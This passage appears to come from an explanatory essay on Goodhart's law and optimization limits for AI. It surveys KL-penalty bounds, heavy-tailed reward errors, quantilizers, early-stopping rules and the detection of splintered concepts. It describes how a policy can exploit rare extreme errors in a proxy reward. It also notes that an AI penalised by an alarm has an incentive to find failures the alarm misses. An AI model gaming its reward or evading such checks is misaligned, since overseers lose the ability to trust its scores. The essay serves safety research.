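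Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million under the original model. One bit of selection can at most double that probability, but a KL divergence of 1 bit from the original model can raise it to nearly 7%.

The gap is much larger for latents that carry a lot of information. In the earlier example of a million-bit channel, Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50 to the channel being broken, and her latent (the message) has a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit. A policy that breaks the channel 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.42 bits from her distribution, but it raises the redundancy error to 10,000 bits.

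*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL divergence, some policy stays within that divergence of the original model and has an average score above the target.

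Such a policy can be constructed by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of scores above it to c/t, where c is a constant. These rare outputs add at least about c to the average score, however high the threshold is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log2(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log2(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

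Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.22 bits. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.0004 bits. If the scores were normally distributed, getting the same increase with a higher threshold would require a larger KL divergence.

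If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, the average quality under such policies approaches a value no higher than the original model's. The theorem shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They think failure is likely if developers cap the divergence at a fixed value, because once the average score is very large, the model can raise it further by making its rare errors more extreme and sacrificing the quality of its other answers.

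The results are much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. If quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise average quality as high as one likes.

Heavy tails also make quantilizers less useful. Kwa and colleagues study an optimizer that keeps everything above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of what the optimizer keeps falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. The bound on hidden harm still holds, but very strong selection brings no benefit to offset that harm.

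Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats (19 bits) from the language model, but would raise the average score by only about 0.03. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

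Light tails are not enough if the error depends on quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, but for the rest it has a random error with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in the earlier reward-model experiments.

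A bounded score makes a KL penalty safer. When the objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence in nats, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, no output becomes more than e^5, or about 148, times as likely. The exact optimum therefore applies at most 7.2 bits of selection, and the bound on redundancy error applies again. But bounding the score can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

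Penalizing unlikely actions one by one is less safe than penalizing KL divergence. According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent that maximizes its score minus a per-action penalty tends to settle on a single action. If that action does great hidden harm, the agent does that harm every time.

### Stopping early

Developers can watch the optimization and stop when further progress becomes risky, instead of fixing the amount of selection beforehand. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect rewards. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Each reward function is then a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and the angle between two directions measures how much the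 reward functions disagree.

At first, the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. Not every combination of frequencies is possible, so the agent eventually reaches a boundary. It then has to move along the boundary in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the developers know that the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's. Under the stopping rule, the agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, the agent stops when the gain falls below half the maximum. At that point it is moving more than 60° away from the proxy's direction, so if the true reward's direction were 30° from the proxy's on the opposite side, the true reward would start to fall.

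Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, including grids up to 14 squares on a side and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions and created proxies at various distances from the true one. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, strong optimization left the true reward below an earlier peak. The rule prevented this every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

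Some loss of reward is unavoidable because the rule stops as soon as any reward function within θ would start to fall. In the 80.7% of cases without a drop, stopping early could only reduce reward or leave it unchanged. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was smaller, so better information about the true reward allows more optimization.

If θ is too small, the rule may stop too late and, in the worst case, do no better than unlimited optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way developers learned the proxy, or by comparing the proxy with expert judgments. A low naturality error would not provide this estimate, because the error is an average over the reference distribution, while θ also depends on actions and states that almost never occur there. The rule also assumes that the true reward has a value in every state, so it can help with a broken readout or a wrong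 latent, but not with a concept that has no single value in the new state.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. This fits the stopping rule, which works only if someone supplies a correct θ. The paper adds that limited data, model size and computing power keep a trained system from fully satisfying even a perfectly specified objective. For a general-purpose system, θ would have to allow for these training errors as well as mistakes in the objective.

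More recent experiments give some evidence that a less exact limit can help. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on language models, a KL penalty probably prevented a collapse in quality but did not keep the score accurate.

### Noticing that a concept has splintered

Limiting selection may rule out useful states along with dangerous ones. For example, a chemist might need a gas hotter than any in the training data. To let an AI pursue such states, its designers need a way to revise the concept when it stops working.

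The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses "model splintering" for what happens when a person or an AI moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and a goal defined in the old model becomes ambiguous or no longer works. *Technical model refinement formalism*, an early version of this idea, which a later version has mostly replaced, represents a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. For the divided container of gas, the old model has one temperature feature and the new model has a separate temperature for each half, so the instruction "heat the gas to 400 K" is clear in the old model but ambiguous in the new one.

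A concept can splinter because the world has changed, as when an AI heats only one half of the container. Designers can make this less likely by restricting what the AI does. A concept can also splinter because the AI has learned more about an unchanged world, as when Bob finds out that the channel works and adopts the message as a latent. Designers would have to detect this by comparing the AI's concepts before and after it learns.

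Because the latent is redundant, the AI can estimate it separately from each observable and stop if the estimates differ by much more than usual. In the divided container, the estimates from different chunks would differ by 200 K. This check would not detect a failure of mediation, which doesn't show in any single state. It would also not detect a wrong latent, since the pressure estimates from all the chunks can match when the real target is temperature.

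An AI that loses reward whenever the alarm sounds also has an incentive to find failures that don't trigger it. Limiting selection helps here too. If undetected failures make up one in a million outcomes under the base distribution, choosing from the top 1% raises their share to at most one in 10,000.

### Several extensions fit the old data

Once the alarm has sounded, the AI needs a new version of its goal, a step Armstrong calls concept extrapolation. The difficulty is that many versions agree with everything the AI has seen. When one half of the gas is at 400 K and the other at 200 K, "the temperature" could mean any of these:

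| Possible meaning | Value | What the AI would still have to do to reach 400 K |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the hottest part | 400 K | Nothing |
| Average over the atoms | 300 K | Add heat to either half |
| Temperature of the coldest part | 200 K | Heat the cold half to 400 K |

In a gas at equilibrium, all three are the same, so no amount of data from such gases could show which one the designers meant.

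The number of ways to extend a yes-or-no concept without changing any old answer doubles with each new kind of state it has to cover, so 20 new kinds allow 2^20, or about a million, extensions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the same point about trained networks, noting that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are correct everywhere.

Requiring the new concept to be natural in the new regime narrows the choice to essentially one candidate for each set of observables, because two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. For the divided container, that candidate is the pair of temperatures, one for each half. But the old instruction could then refer to the higher temperature, the lower one or the average. All three are functions of the same pair, and naturality gives no reason to prefer one of them.

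An agent can avoid choosing among the plausible extensions by looking for a plan that succeeds under all of them. Heating the cold half to 400 K satisfies all three readings in the table, and it takes no more heat than raising the average to 400 K in any other way. In other cases, no such plan may exist. Karwowski and colleagues derive a similar training objective, which maximizes the lowest reward among all reward functions within θ of the proxy. The objective subtracts a penalty for movement at right angles to the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with θ.

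They also suggest combining their stopping rule with further learning. An agent would optimize its current estimate of the reward until the remaining uncertainty matters, then gather more information. An AI could do the same with a splintered concept. It would stop at the divided container, ask which temperature the chemist cares about, and continue once it knows. Its developers would then have to check mediation and redundancy again in the new regime, where they may have few examples to test.

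Asking works if people have a preference they haven't expressed. The chemist probably knows that the reaction needs the whole gas to be hot. But someone who told an AI to keep people alive may never have decided whether an uploaded mind counts as a person, and more examples of ordinary people won't settle that. Until someone decides, the AI can look for plans that are acceptable under either answer, or not act on the matter.
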